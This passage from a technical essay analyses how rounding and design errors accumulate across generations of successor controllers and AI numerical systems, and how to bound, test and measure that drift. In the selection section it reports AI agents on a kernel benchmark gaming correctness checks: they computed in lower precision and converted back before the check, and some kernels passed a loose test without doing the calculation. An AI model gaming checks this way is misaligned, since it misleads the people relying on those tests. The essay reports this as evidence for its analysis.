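The first step adds 0.0001, so this chain starts out better than the original one, but it first exceeds the margin at the 25th successor. A fixed tolerance of 0.0001 per link would keep the chain within the margin until the 90th. By the 100th successor, the fixed tolerance gives a bound of 0.011, while the percentage rule gives about 13.8, which is useless because the command lies between 0 and 1.

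Errors can also multiply when a designer computes the successor from its predecessor's outputs. Suppose each controller stores a table of commands, and a rule T fills the new table from the old one. If two old tables differ by at most t, the new tables that T produces from them differ by at most L × t. This L is the amplification factor. Assume too that T would turn a perfect table into another perfect table, and let d be the largest new error that a step introduces, through rounding for example. Then, with each difference taken at its largest over all inputs,

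|S_n − f| ≤ |S_n − T(S_{n−1})| + |T(S_{n−1}) − T(f)| ≤ d + L × e_{n−1}.

Here d bounds the new error added in the step, not the difference between the two finished controllers. If T does not reproduce a perfect table exactly, d must also include that discrepancy.

For a rule that computes each new entry as a weighted sum of old ones, L is the sum of the weights with their signs ignored:

- Averaging two neighbouring entries gives L = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1.
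- Taking 80% of the old entry and 20% of a fresh calculation from the formula gives L = 0.8, because only the old entry carries an inherited error.
- Extrapolating a tenth of a step beyond two entries takes 1.1 times the nearer one minus 0.1 times the other, so L = 1.2. The two errors may have opposite signs, in which case the subtraction adds them.
- Extrapolating half a step takes 1.5 times the nearer entry minus 0.5 times the other, so L = 2.

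To solve the recurrence, substitute each bound into the next:

e_1 = L × e_0 + d

e_2 = L² × e_0 + (L + 1) × d

e_n = L^n × e_0 + (1 + L + L² + … + L^(n−1)) × d.

The sum in brackets is n when L is 1, and (L^n − 1)/(L − 1) otherwise. The brake's bounds below assume that e_0 and d are both 0.001.

| Generation | L = 0.8 | L = 1 | L = 1.2 | L = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 | 0.0010 |
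| 1 | 0.0018 | 0.0020 | 0.0022 | 0.0030 |
| 2 | 0.0024 | 0.0030 | 0.0036 | 0.0070 |
| 3 | 0.0030 | 0.0040 | 0.0054 | 0.0150 |
| 5 | 0.0037 | 0.0060 | 0.0099 | 0.0630 |
| 6 | 0.0040 | 0.0070 | 0.0129 | 0.1270 |
| 9 | 0.0045 | 0.0100 | 0.0260 | 1.0230 |
| 10 | 0.0046 | 0.0110 | 0.0322 | 2.0470 |

With L = 1.2 the bound exceeds the margin at the sixth successor, and with L = 2 at the third. With L = 0.8 it never exceeds the margin and approaches d/(1 − L) = 0.005, where the inherited error lost in each generation equals the new error added. This limit doesn't depend on e_0, so if S_0 had started with a bound of 0.008, the later bounds would fall towards 0.005.

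A factor L below 1 does not guarantee a small error. A rule that multiplied every command by 0.8 would also have L = 0.8, but it would turn a correct command of 0.500 into 0.400, so d would have to be at least 0.100. The blended table stays close to f because a fifth of every entry comes from the formula. Without some information about f from outside the chain, a rule with L below 1 still makes the controllers converge, but possibly on the wrong commands.

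When L is above 1, greater accuracy adds few generations. Suppose the engineers make both e_0 and d ten times smaller. With L = 1, the last successor within the margin is then the 99th instead of the 9th. With L = 1.2 it is the 15th instead of the 5th, and with L = 2 it is the 5th instead of the 2nd. Each tenfold improvement adds roughly the same number of generations under geometric growth, rather than multiplying the number by about ten as it does under linear growth.

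Amplification would also show up in proofs that compare finished controllers. With L = 2, successive controllers could differ by up to 0.002, 0.004 and 0.008, so a designer could not prove a tolerance of 0.001 for those links. If the designer can prove that tolerance for every link, the linear sum holds even though each controller was computed from the last.

### The same recurrence in equation solvers

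Textbooks on numerical methods use this recurrence to analyse programs that solve differential equations by advancing through time in steps of length h. A solver's *local error* is the error it would add in one step if it started that step from the exact solution. Its *global error* is its difference from the exact solution after many steps. The global error after each step is at most L times the previous global error plus the new local error.

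In the equation y' = y, y grows at a rate equal to its own value. Euler's method, the simplest solver, multiplies both y and any existing error by 1 + h at each step, where h is the step size. Ten steps of 0.1 multiply an initial error by 1.1^10, or about 2.59. A thousand steps of 0.001 cover the same period and multiply it by about 2.717. The total factor over this period stays below e, about 2.718, however many steps the solver takes, because shorter steps bring 1 + h closer to 1. The local errors also shrink faster than the number of steps grows, so the global error shrinks as the steps get shorter.

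A chain of successors has no fixed period to divide into smaller steps. If each generation multiplies the error by L = 1.2, a thousand generations multiply an initial error by 1.2^1000. Smaller design changes help only if they bring L closer to 1 quickly enough to make up for the larger number of generations.

Solvers can also amplify errors that should fade. The exact solution of y' = −30y shrinks rapidly, but Euler's method with steps of 0.1 multiplies y by 1 − 3 = −2 at each step, so errors double and change sign every time. The brake's designer could produce the same effect by overcorrecting. If S_1 brakes 0.001 too hard and S_2 applies three times the necessary correction, S_2 brakes 0.002 too little.

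### Relative errors and feedback within a run

Small relative errors compound from one generation to the next, as rounding errors do in a dot product, but the total stays close to their sum. If each generation can change the output by one part in 10 million, a million generations can change it by 10.5%, compared with 10% by simple addition.

Hallman (2021), in *A Refined Probabilistic Error Bound for Sums*, derives this kind of recurrence for a computer adding up a list of numbers. If s_k is the exact running total after k numbers and δ_k is the relative rounding error at that step, the error E_k in the computed total obeys

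E_k = (1 + δ_k) × E_{k−1} + s_k × δ_k.

L is 1 + δ_k, which is very close to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. The new error depends on the total, s_k, so it can grow with the total even though L has little effect.

This approximation becomes inaccurate after far fewer errors in coarser formats. Bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in AI training, has a unit roundoff u of 2^-8, or about 0.4%. A hundred such errors add up to 39%, but they can compound to 48%. The standard safe bound for n errors, which Shi also gives, is nu/(1 − nu). This is 64% for a hundred errors, and the formula gives no bound for 256 or more.

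Feedback within a single run can also be mistaken for growth across generations. The brake's commands change the car's speed, which changes the later commands, so an early error can affect the rest of the run. Suppose that, with this feedback included, a command error of 0.001 moves the stopping point by at most 0.1 metres (an invented figure). Then e_0 and each link tolerance contribute at most 0.1 metres, and S_9 stops within 1 metre of where f would have stopped the car. If the feedback were twice as strong, each contribution would be at most 0.2 metres and the total at most 2 metres. The total would still grow linearly with the number of generations, because a successor inherits its predecessor's code but not the state of its last run, and every run starts from the car's actual speed and distance.

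Feedback during training can amplify errors much more. In *Broken Symmetry in BF16 Attention*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2026) trained a 450-million-parameter transformer on 50 billion tokens using FlashAttention-3, a fast program for computing attention, the step that determines which earlier tokens matter. Training went normally for 25 billion tokens. Then the gradient, which is used to update the weights, grew a thousandfold. The run ended with a loss 0.2 nats higher than the same run with 32-bit attention, although no number had overflowed.

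Part of the cause was rounding error in gradient values that should add up to exactly zero in each row. Rounding them to bfloat16 left a small remainder, which the program multiplied by the average key. The resulting error raised the attention scores, and larger scores came with larger keys, which increased the error again. This happened in only two of the 24 layers. When Chen and colleagues froze the model and redid the gradient calculation for those two layers in 32-bit arithmetic, the total gradient shrank by a factor of more than 100.

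Whether this kind of growth carries over depends on what the next generation inherits. A model trained from scratch begins with small keys, so the feedback has to build up again. If the designer instead continues training from the predecessor's weights, the new model starts with large keys, and the two generations behave like one long run with L above 1. A value of L measured in the healthy first half of the run would not have predicted the second half, so a proof needs a value that holds for every state the chain can reach.

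### Worst-case sums and random cancellation

The sum of the tolerances is the worst case, in which every error has the same sign. If the errors were independent and equally likely to be positive or negative, many would cancel, and their typical total would grow with the square root of the number of links. For nine links with such errors spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001, the typical (root-mean-square) total is about 0.0017, compared with a worst case of 0.009.

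Numerical analysts have long used square-root growth as a rule of thumb for rounding errors. Higham and Mary turned it into a theorem by treating the errors as independent random variables with an average of zero. Hallman extends their later work, which requires only that each error average zero whatever the earlier errors were. If the links of a chain met that condition, the same method would show that, with probability at least 1 − p, the total of n link errors is at most

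λ × d × √n, where λ = √(2 ln(2/p)).

The factor λ grows slowly as the permitted failure probability p shrinks. It is 2.7 for 5%, 5.4 for one in a million and below 9 for one in 10^16. But the probabilistic bound improves on the ordinary sum only once √n exceeds λ. The table gives the last successor whose brake stays within its margin under each method, with e_0 = 0.001.

| Link tolerance | Worst-case sum | 5% failure probability | One-in-a-million failure probability |
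|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 9 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.0001 | 90 | 1,097 | 279 |

With the original tolerance, accepting a 5% chance of failure gains one generation. If the accepted chance is one in a million, the probabilistic method is worse than the ordinary sum, so the engineers would use the sum. Cancellation between errors becomes valuable only when the margin is many times the link tolerance.

Rounding errors often behave roughly this way. Hallman added up random numbers in two 16-bit formats and found that his bounds were about ten times too large but grew at the right rate. Shi also reports that √n matches observed errors far better than n does. The assumption is still false for ordinary hardware, which rounds the same number the same way every time. *Probabilistic Error Analysis for Inner Products* (2019) notes an old objection that rounding errors do not behave like random variables. Shi's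 model fails on structured inputs, such as a table of identical values, because the same rounding error repeats.

Qiu and Yao (2025), in *Why Low-Precision Transformer Training Fails*, traced a training failure to rounding errors that did not cancel. A GPT-2 model trained with bfloat16 and an earlier version of FlashAttention would run normally for several thousand steps before its loss suddenly exploded. In the steps before the failure, the errors in one part of the calculation had a consistently positive total and pushed the weights in nearly the same direction each time, so their effects accumulated. Qiu and Yao reduced the bias with a small change to the program, and training became stable.

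Even a small bias eventually outweighs random error. Suppose the brake's link errors are spread evenly between −0.0006 and 0.001, so they average 0.0002. After 100 links, this bias adds up to 0.02, about four times the typical random error. *Bias- and Variance-Aware Probabilistic Rounding Error Analysis for Floating-Point Arithmetic* (2024) therefore drops the assumption that errors average zero and lets an analyst include a known bias.

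*Stochastic rounding* removes the bias in the hardware instead. The processor rounds up or down at random, choosing the nearer number more often. In three-decimal arithmetic, 0.4164 becomes 0.416 with a probability of 60% and 0.417 with a probability of 40%, so the average result is still 0.4164. Hallman's bound for errors that average zero then holds without further assumptions about the rounding. Real processors use a limited number of random bits, however, which leaves a small bias. *Probabilistic error analysis of limited-precision stochastic rounding* (2024) gives an error bound with one part that grows with √n and another that grows with n. Each extra random bit halves the linear part. Ignoring constants, the linear part overtakes the √n part after about 4^r operations with r random bits, or 256 for four bits and 65,536 for eight.

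### How selection can undo the cancellation

An optimiser can create a bias even when the errors of the individual candidates are random. Suppose passengers prefer gentler braking, and each generation produces m candidate successors with errors spread evenly between −0.001 and 0.001. Every candidate passes the proof, and the optimiser keeps the one that brakes least. On average, the winner's error is

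−0.001 × (m − 1)/(m + 1).

The expected error per round is zero with one candidate, −0.00082 with ten and −0.00098 with 100. After nine rounds of choosing from 100 candidates, the controller brakes about 0.0088 less than S_0, almost the worst case of 0.009. Random errors without selection would typically reach only 0.0017.

Any goal that correlates with the sign of the error can have the same effect as a preference for gentle braking. Optimising for speed can similarly affect the size of the error, since faster arithmetic is usually less accurate. *SOL-ExecBench* (2026), a benchmark on which AI agents write fast GPU kernels, provides evidence of this. The agents' most common way of cheating was to compute in a less precise format than the task required and convert the result back before the check. This accounted for 259 kernels, or 6.4% of all submissions. The extra errors were within the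 check's tolerance, so the agents could give up accuracy for speed and still pass.

Programs can use up a tolerance without any such pressure. *How Much of a Real Workload Can LLM-Generated GPU Kernels Actually Reach?* (2026) describes a task from KernelBench, another benchmark for AI-written kernels, where every correct output was about 0.0000025 but the test accepted errors of up to 0.01. Two AI-written kernels passed without doing the calculation, although nobody had trained or prompted the model to exploit the test. Both kernels could also have been proved to meet that tolerance, because a link tolerance 4,000 times larger than the output allows almost any result.

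The worst-case sum remains valid in all these cases because it assumes nothing about the direction or typical size of the errors. To use the square-root bound, the designer would need a source of randomness that the optimiser cannot influence. Stochastic rounding provides one for the arithmetic, but not for the choice between designs. Even for the arithmetic, it stops working if the optimiser can rerun a calculation and keep the result that scores best.

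## Carrying input ranges and decision thresholds forward

A chain of successors can stay within every tolerance and still fail. The sums above hold only for inputs that every proof in the chain covers. They also limit only how much a number can change, but many systems turn numbers into decisions, which a tiny change can reverse.

### Ranges that shrink

Because the triangle inequality adds up differences at one and the same input, the accumulated bound e_0 + d_1 + … + d_n holds only on

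D_0 ∩ D_1 ∩ … ∩ D_n,

the set of inputs that belong to all of these ranges. Suppose the brake's proofs all cover speeds from 0 to 40 metres per second but differ in the distances they cover.

| Generation | Distances its own proof covers | Distances the chain covers | Accumulated bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 to 200 m | 5 to 200 m | 0.001 |
| 1 | 20 to 200 m | 20 to 200 m | 0.002 |
| 2 | 5 to 80 m | 20 to 80 m | 0.003 |
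| 3 | 100 to 200 m | none | 0.004 |

The bound for S_3 is well below the margin of 0.010, but it holds only because there are no inputs left in its range. At 40 metres per second with 150 metres to go, f gives 0.667. The proof for S_2 covers distances only up to 80 metres, so S_2 could give 0 here. S_3 has to match S_2 to within 0.001, so it could also give 0. The car would then fail to brake even though all four proofs were correct.

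If an earlier proof leaves out some inputs, a later proof with a wide range doesn't restore the guarantee for them. The proof for S_2 covers distances down to 5 metres, but it compares S_2 with S_1, and no proof limits what S_1 does below 20 metres. The engineers can avoid the problem by fixing the operating range at the start and rejecting any successor whose proofs do not cover all of it. Several proofs can cover the range together, for example one for distances below 20 metres and another for the rest.

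### When one system's output becomes the next one's input

A different rule applies when a designer computes the successor from its predecessor's outputs, as when the rule T fills a new table of commands from the old one. Let Y be the set of exact outputs. The running system's outputs can lie up to e_n outside Y, so the next step needs a proof that covers the enlarged set:

{y + t : y in Y, |t| ≤ e_n} ⊆ D_{n+1}.

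The brake's exact commands run from 0 to 1, but a bound of 0.001 permits table entries from −0.001 to 1.001, so a proof about T must cover old commands in that wider range. If T takes the square root of an entry, for example to work out the speed that led to it, an entry of −0.001 produces "not a number".

Suppose instead that T extrapolates with L = 1.2 and that its proof covers commands from −0.003 to 1.003. The bounds for S_0, S_1 and S_2 were 0.0010, 0.0022 and 0.0036. The designer can therefore use T to build S_1 from S_0 and S_2 from S_1, but not S_3 from S_2, because an entry of S_2 might be as low as −0.0036, which is below the proof's range. S_3 would still have been within the margin, since its bound would have been only 0.0054.

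In this case, the designer can easily fix the problem by replacing every entry below 0 with 0 and every entry above 1 with 1 before applying T. This never increases the error, because the exact command is always between 0 and 1. Where the exact outputs have no such limits, the designer has to prove T correct on a wider range or reduce e_n. Murray's overflow check similarly widens the range of each layer's inputs within a single network by the rounding error so far.

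### Ariane 5

A range can also fail when the successor's code is the same as its predecessor's. On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up about 40 seconds into its flight sequence. The Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996) traces the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system's software was practically the same as on Ariane 4.

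One step in that software converted a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The number, called the horizontal bias, depended on the rocket's horizontal velocity. During development, engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in operations of this kind. They protected four but left the other three, including the horizontal bias, unprotected because they wanted to keep the computer's workload below 80% and believed these values were either physically limited or far below the maximum.

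On Ariane 4 the horizontal bias stayed below the limit. Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast, and about 37 seconds into the sequence the value became too large to convert. The computer shut itself down, as its specification required for any such error. The backup unit could not take over because it ran the same software and had failed in the same way a moment earlier. The main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not happened.

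In error-budget terms, the link tolerance for this conversion was zero. Comparing the two programs on the same inputs would have shown no difference, because only the inputs had changed. The project partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, so nobody tested the unit against it. According to the Inquiry Board, a ground test with simulated accelerations would have exposed the fault.

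The calculation served no purpose on Ariane 5 after lift-off. The team had kept it so that the two rockets would have the same software, presumably because changing working code seemed unwise. The Board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption about the values the software receives and check the range of every internal variable. It also wanted each mission-critical device to come with a statement of its operating limits, which D_n provides in a certificate.

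### Narrower number formats

AI developers now create a similar risk when they move a model to a shorter number format. Micikevicius, Stosic and colleagues (2022) defined two 8-bit formats for neural networks in *FP8 Formats for Deep Learning*. E5M2 goes up to 57,344, but E4M3, which they recommend for weights and for the values passed between layers, stops at 448. A value of 1,000 fits in a 16-bit format that goes up to 65,504 but is too large for E4M3.

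At 40 metres per second with 200 metres to go, the brake program divides v² = 1,600 by 16d = 3,200 and gets 0.5. If the hardware replaces numbers that are too large for E4M3 with 448, both become 448, the quotient becomes 1, and the program commands full braking. E4M3 is also too coarse for the brake, since one rounding can introduce an error of about 6%. Almost any test would reveal the rounding error, but a test at 15 metres per second with 25 metres to go would miss the overflow, because the two numbers are then only 225 and 400.

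Rearranging the calculation can bring its values back into range. In exact arithmetic, (v/4)²/d is the same formula, but neither number in the division exceeds 200. For neural networks, Micikevicius and colleagues recommend multiplying each group of values by a scaling factor before conversion, so that the largest comes close to 448. One factor may not suit every part of a network. They measured the perplexity of a 1.3-billion-parameter language model, a measure of prediction error where lower is better. When they converted only the inputs to matrix multiplications, several settings, each applied to the whole network, matched the 16-bit model. When they also converted the values that bypass each layer, no single setting was accurate enough, and the format's standard setting gave a perplexity of 12.59 instead of the 16-bit model's 10.19.

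A scaling factor adds the precondition that values stay within a certain range. If an engineer chooses the factor from sample data whose largest value is 3,200, a later input that produces 4,000 will overflow. A successor that runs identical code for different users could fail this way, much as Ariane 5 did.

The result of an overflow also depends on the hardware and software. In *Golden Ruler*, Vasilev (2026) notes that 1,000 becomes 448 in some implementations of E4M3 and "not a number" in others, and that the industry specification permits both. On Apple's chip for neural networks, a one-bit setting selects between the two, according to *Apple Neural Engine* (2026).

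Neither behaviour is always safer. After the Ariane 5 failure, the Board recommended that sensors never stop sending their best estimates. Limiting the horizontal bias to 32,767 would probably have saved the rocket, which no longer needed that calculation. For the brake, however, a limit of 448 produces a plausible but wrong command, while "not a number" at least lets the car detect the fault and switch to a backup.

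### Decisions near a threshold

Even inside the proved range, a small error can have a large effect if the program makes a yes-or-no decision. Suppose the car makes an emergency stop, with full braking, whenever the calculated command reaches 0.600. In some situation the exact calculation f gives 0.5995 and S_0 gives 0.6002. The two differ by less than 0.001, but the car would brake at 0.5995 using f and at 1 using S_0.

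Numerical analysts call a condition an *unstable test* if it can have different outcomes in exact and rounded arithmetic. Goubault and Putot (2013), in *Robustness analysis of finite precision implementations*, give the example of a program that adds 2 to x if x is at most 2 and otherwise leaves x unchanged. For x = 2, the exact answer is 4. If an earlier error changes x to 2.0001, the program returns 2.0001, so an input error of 0.0001 becomes an output error of almost 2.

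An analysis that assumes both calculations take the same branch would wrongly report an error of about 0.0001 here. Goubault and Putot found this assumption in all the existing tools for tracking numerical errors, and they extended their own tool to calculate the size of the jump and the inputs that can trigger it. Some later methods still rely on the assumption. For instance, *Numerical Fuzz* (2024) presents a programming language that can bound a program's rounding error only when the exact and rounded calculations take the same branch.

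In a chain, the affected region grows with the deviation. S_n can decide differently from f wherever the exact command is within e_n of 0.600. At 20 metres per second, this region is a stretch of road about 14 centimetres long for S_0 and 1.4 metres long for S_9.

### Choosing the highest score

The same thing happens when a system picks the option with the highest score, as a classifier does, or as a language model does when choosing its next token. If each score can be wrong by up to e, the highest score can fall by e while another rises by e. The choice is certain to stay the same only if the gap between the top two scores is greater than 2e.

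Du, Khan and colleagues (2026), in *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant*, measured how often such choices change. They ran the same language models on the same prompts and hardware, once in bfloat16 and once in float16, always choosing the highest-scoring token. Depending on the model and the task, between 49% and 100% of the prompts produced different text in the two formats.

TinyLlama, the smallest model, produced different text on 59 of 100 mathematics problems. In 30 of these, the two best tokens had exactly the same bfloat16 score at the point of measurement. The best token's median lead over the second was about 0.00001 where the texts diverged and 5.9 in comparable cases where they agreed. The accumulated rounding error inside the network was about the same in both groups, so the size of the lead mattered more than the size of the error. Once one token differs, the model continues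 from a different text, so further differences usually follow.

A changed token does not always change the result. On a set of programming problems, one model wrote identical code in both formats only 26.2% of the time, but the two versions either both passed or both failed the tests 97.6% of the time. On 100 mathematics problems, the same model got 27 right in one format and 28 in the other, yet 19 problems were right in only one of the two. An engineer who needs every individual answer to stay the same therefore can't rely on a stable average score.

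### Proving a gap, and what it costs

One remedy is to act only when the number is clearly on one side of the threshold. Titolo, Muñoz and colleagues (2018), in *Eliminating Unstable Tests in Floating-Point Programs*, describe how to rewrite a program automatically to do this. Where the original program tests whether a number is above zero, the new one takes the first branch only if the number exceeds the error bound, and the second only if it is below minus the error bound. Otherwise, it returns a warning. They proved in the PVS proof assistant that the new program gives a warning whenever the exact and rounded calculations would take different branches.

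The main example comes from a NASA system that checks whether a drone is inside a permitted area. The rewritten program gave the same answers as the original on points scattered at random over the surrounding square. It always gave a warning on points very close to the boundary, and the share of false warnings approached 50% as the points moved closer. The warnings are useful only if something else can take over.

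S_0 would warn when its brake command is between 0.599 and 0.601. S_9 would need a band from 0.590 to 0.610, so warnings become more frequent as the chain grows. A slower 64-bit calculation directly from the formula could settle nearly all of these cases.

Du and colleagues tried a version of this for language models. When the lead was below 0.001, they repeated the final step, which calculates the scores, in 32-bit arithmetic. They did this for about 1% of tokens, and it added less than 4% to the running time. On the mathematics problems, it raised the share of TinyLlama's texts that were identical from 41% to 63%. But the typical error in a score was about 0.026, so a lead of 0.001 is far too small to guarantee the choice, and in 29 of the 59 diverging cases the lead was above 0.001. The benefit also disappeared when the model processed eight or more prompts together.

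A higher limit catches more changes but causes more unnecessary checks. *MarginGate* (2026), which uses a similar method, reports that many of its checks are precautionary because few tokens change.

Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, look for a proof that covers many inputs at once. They point out that a new network can stay within a tolerance of the old one on every score and still choose a different class for some inputs. When engineers shrink a network by removing some of its weights, a few choices almost always change, so proving that all of them stay the same is usually impossible. Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same choice only where the old network's confidence is at least δ. In that case, its lead over every other class is at least

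ln(δ / (1 − δ)).

When the old network is 90% confident, its top score leads the next by at least 2.2, so the new network makes the same choice if every score changes by less than 1.1. If no score changes by more than 0.001, a confidence of 50.1% is enough. Teuber and colleagues' tool proved this property in more than four times as many benchmark cases as a leading general-purpose verifier. The guarantee does not cover inputs on which the old network is unsure.

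Unlike staying within a tolerance, making the same choice is transitive, so if all 100 links hold for some input, S_100 makes exactly the choice that S_0 made. But each proof covers only the inputs on which the previous generation was confident, so the whole chain covers only the inputs on which every generation from S_0 to S_99 was confident. Suppose δ is 90%, and S_0, S_1 and S_2 have confidences of 95%, 91% and 88% on some input. The proofs for S_1 and S_2 cover that input, but the proof for S_3 doesn't.

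### Allowing both outcomes

Another remedy is to accept either branch, provided that the results are close enough. *On Sound Compilation of Reals* (2013) describes a compiler that checks directly whether the results of the exact and rounded calculations stay within the required precision when they take different branches. *Towards a Compiler for Reals* (2014) divides this difference into three parts and bounds each one:

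- the effect of the input error on the branch that the exact calculation takes
- the difference between the two branches in exact arithmetic
- the rounding error in the branch that the program takes.

The brake fails this check because of the second part. Near the threshold, one branch gives about 0.6 and the other gives 1, a difference 40 times the margin.

The engineers could remove the jump by changing the specification before the chain begins. The new f might raise the braking gradually, from 0.6 when the calculated command is 0.6 to full braking when it is 0.7. But over that range the braking rises four times as fast as the calculated command, so f multiplies errors in the command by four. If S_1's calculated command is wrong by 0.002, its braking is wrong by 0.008, which is within the margin. If S_2's command is wrong by 0.003, its braking is wrong by 0.012, which exceeds the margin.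 Without the emergency rule, the proofs lasted until S_9.

### Hardware, precision and the order of operations

The range precondition must also include the conditions under which the program runs. For instance, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0 in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic but 1 in 64-bit. *No Soundness in the Real World* uses the term "deployment environment" for everything that can affect such results, including the number format, the hardware, the software's optimisations and the order of operations.

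The paper's main finding is that a correct bound on the exact network need not hold for the deployed one, and it proves this for the methods that verifiers normally use to allow for rounding. If a verifier adds a list of numbers in one order, its upper and lower limits always enclose the exact sum, but a computer that adds the same numbers in another order can get a result outside those limits. None of the verifiers tested covered every environment.

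The limits are reliable if the environment always works the same way and the verifier follows its exact order of operations, precision and rounding rules. When the order can vary, the verifier has to find the one that gives the most extreme result. According to the paper, there is probably no efficient method for this, and it does not offer a verifier that solves the problem. Murray's later bound for dot products avoids part of this problem because it holds for any order of addition, but it still assumes a particular number format and ordinary rounding.

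The order of additions often varies. Servers usually process several users' requests together, and *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that the software chooses the order according to the batch size. Other users' requests can therefore change which token ranks first. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) compared 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. Results varied between them in bfloat16 but hardly at all in 32-bit arithmetic.

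Benchmark scores also depend on the software that runs the model. *Vega-Fafnir* (2026) cites a comparison of five such programs in which changing only the program moved scores by up to 16.6 percentage points. Engineers can force a fixed order of operations, but the same paper cites a finding that this slows matrix multiplication by up to 63%.

S_n stands for a system as it runs on real hardware, so the same program on a new chip counts as a new generation. Suppose the proofs up to S_3 concern one chip, and the proof for S_4 compares the S_3 and S_4 programs on another. The chain has a gap, because S_3 can give different results on the two chips, and the engineers need an additional proof to link them. If that proof has a tolerance of 0.001, it uses as much of the brake's margin as a redesign would, and the last successor within the margin is S_8 instead of S_9.

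## Measuring how far a successor has really moved

The brake's proofs stop guaranteeing safety at the tenth successor, which may still be within 0.001 of f or may really have drifted. The engineers can't tell which from the proofs, so they have to run the controllers and measure.

### Comparing every generation with the same reference

The measurement needs a program that calculates f much more accurately than the controllers do. For the brake, calculating v²/(16d) in 64-bit arithmetic is accurate enough, since the rounding error is only about 2 × 10^-16. The engineers have to write this program from the formula, because running S_3's code in 64-bit arithmetic would remove its rounding errors but keep its shortcuts, such as a coarse table of stored commands.

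They then run every generation on the same inputs and record two differences for each input x, S_n(x) − f(x) and S_n(x) − S_{n−1}(x). They keep the plus and minus signs, because signed differences add up exactly:

S_n(x) − f(x) = [S_0(x) − f(x)] + [S_1(x) − S_0(x)] + … + [S_n(x) − S_{n−1}(x)].

Suppose the terms on the right for S_4 are +0.0003, −0.0006, +0.0005, −0.0004 and +0.0003. Then S_4 is only 0.0001 above f, although e_4 is 0.005. If all five terms were +0.0004 instead, each link would look just as harmless, but S_4 would be 0.002 above f.

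The next step is to compare the measurements with the proved bounds. If S_n differs from S_{n−1} by more than d_n on an input that the proof covers, either the proof is wrong or the running program breaks one of the proof's assumptions, for example because a compiler changed the order of operations. If every link is within its tolerance but S_n differs from f by more than e_n, the triangle inequality implies that the fault must be in the certificate for S_0 or in the reference program.

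Comparing a successor only with its predecessor can also make an improvement look like an error. Debian's copy of *test_minifier.py*, a test file from the PyTorch library for neural networks, contains an example. The program multiplies 655 by 100 in 16-bit arithmetic and subtracts the product from 65,504. The product should be 65,500, but the format rounds it to 65,504, so the original program returns 0. PyTorch's compiler produces a version that keeps the product in a longer format and returns the correct answer, 4. Comparing the two versions gives an accuracy error, and only a 64-bit run shows that the compiled version is right.

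PyTorch's *Major updates to the after AOT accuracy minifier* describes a debugging tool that runs the compiled and original programs alongside a 64-bit version and reports where they diverge. The tool also runs the model twice to find operations that give different results on identical inputs. A chain of successors needs the same precaution, because if two runs of S_4 can differ by 0.0002, a difference of 0.0001 between S_4 and S_5 is not evidence that the redesign had any effect.

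### Scatter, bias and growth at the edge

The table shows three invented sets of results for S_4 at 20 metres per second. Each entry is S_4's command minus the exact one.

| Distance | Random scatter | Constant bias | Growth at the edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 m | +0.0003 | +0.0021 | 0.0000 |
| 80 m | −0.0004 | +0.0019 | +0.0001 |
| 120 m | +0.0001 | +0.0020 | +0.0002 |
| 160 m | −0.0002 | +0.0020 | +0.0009 |
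| 200 m | +0.0002 | +0.0021 | +0.0038 |

All of these results are within e_4 = 0.005, but they call for different responses.

Random scatter usually comes from rounding, and here it suggests that the bound is loose. The engineers can check this by running S_4's code in a finer number format, because rounding errors shrink with the unit roundoff, while errors from a different formula stay the same. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that, in four language models, the probability of the top-ranked token had a typical standard deviation across runs with different settings of 0.0022 to 0.0054 in bfloat16 and 0.0003 to 0.0008 in float16. The variation was about seven times smaller in float16, which has one eighth of bfloat16's unit roundoff. If S_10 shows only small scatter, the engineers have no guarantee but good reason to expect that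 a direct proof against f would succeed.

A constant bias is real drift. If each of the four successors added 0.0005 and later ones did the same, the controllers would reach the margin at the 20th successor. The cause could be a wrong constant or an optimiser that keeps choosing the candidate that brakes harder. The signed link differences show which generations contributed.

Growth near the edge of the range suggests that a method is failing there, for example because a successor extrapolates beyond the last entry in a table. The worst error may lie between the tested points, so the engineers need more tests near 200 metres and at other speeds. They may have to reject the successor if its proof can't cover the whole operating range.

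In *The Correctness Illusion in LLM-Generated GPU Kernels*, Sarkar (2026) planted typical AI transcription errors in nine kernels. All nine passed a standard test on inputs of one fixed size. A comparison with a 64-bit reference on inputs of many sizes caught all nine and passed all 15 correct kernels. Some of the bugs affected almost every input. For instance, a kernel that left out a factor of 0.5 failed 29 of 30 cases. Sarkar explains that the standard test missed such bugs because its tolerance was larger than the bias they introduced.

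Other bugs appeared only at certain sizes. One kernel mishandled the end of a row when the row's length did not fit the hardware's block size. It failed 13 of 30 randomly chosen cases and 6 of 10 cases with awkward sizes, but none of the 10 with regular sizes. A tighter tolerance would catch the constant errors, but catching the errors at the end of a row requires better test inputs. Sarkar wrote the bugs deliberately, so the experiment doesn't show how often AI systems make them.

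### What a sample leaves out

If a million randomly chosen inputs all pass, we can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in a million inputs fail. If the brake issues 100 commands a second, a failure rate of three in a million would still mean about one bad command per hour of braking. The estimate applies only to inputs drawn the same way as the test inputs, and a car on an icy hill may produce very different ones.

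More inputs of the same kind may add little. *KernelBench* (2025), the benchmark for AI-written kernels, reports testing 100 kernels on five random inputs and then on 100 inputs. Fifty kernels passed every time, 19 gave wrong values every time, and the rest failed for other reasons, such as not compiling. No kernel passed on some inputs and failed on others. But all the inputs for a task had the same size, so the experiment could not reveal bugs like the one at the end of Sarkar's rows.

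A measurement can still form part of a proof, as in Murray's certifier, but the proof also needs a separate argument to cover the unmeasured inputs.

### Acceptance limits from measured differences

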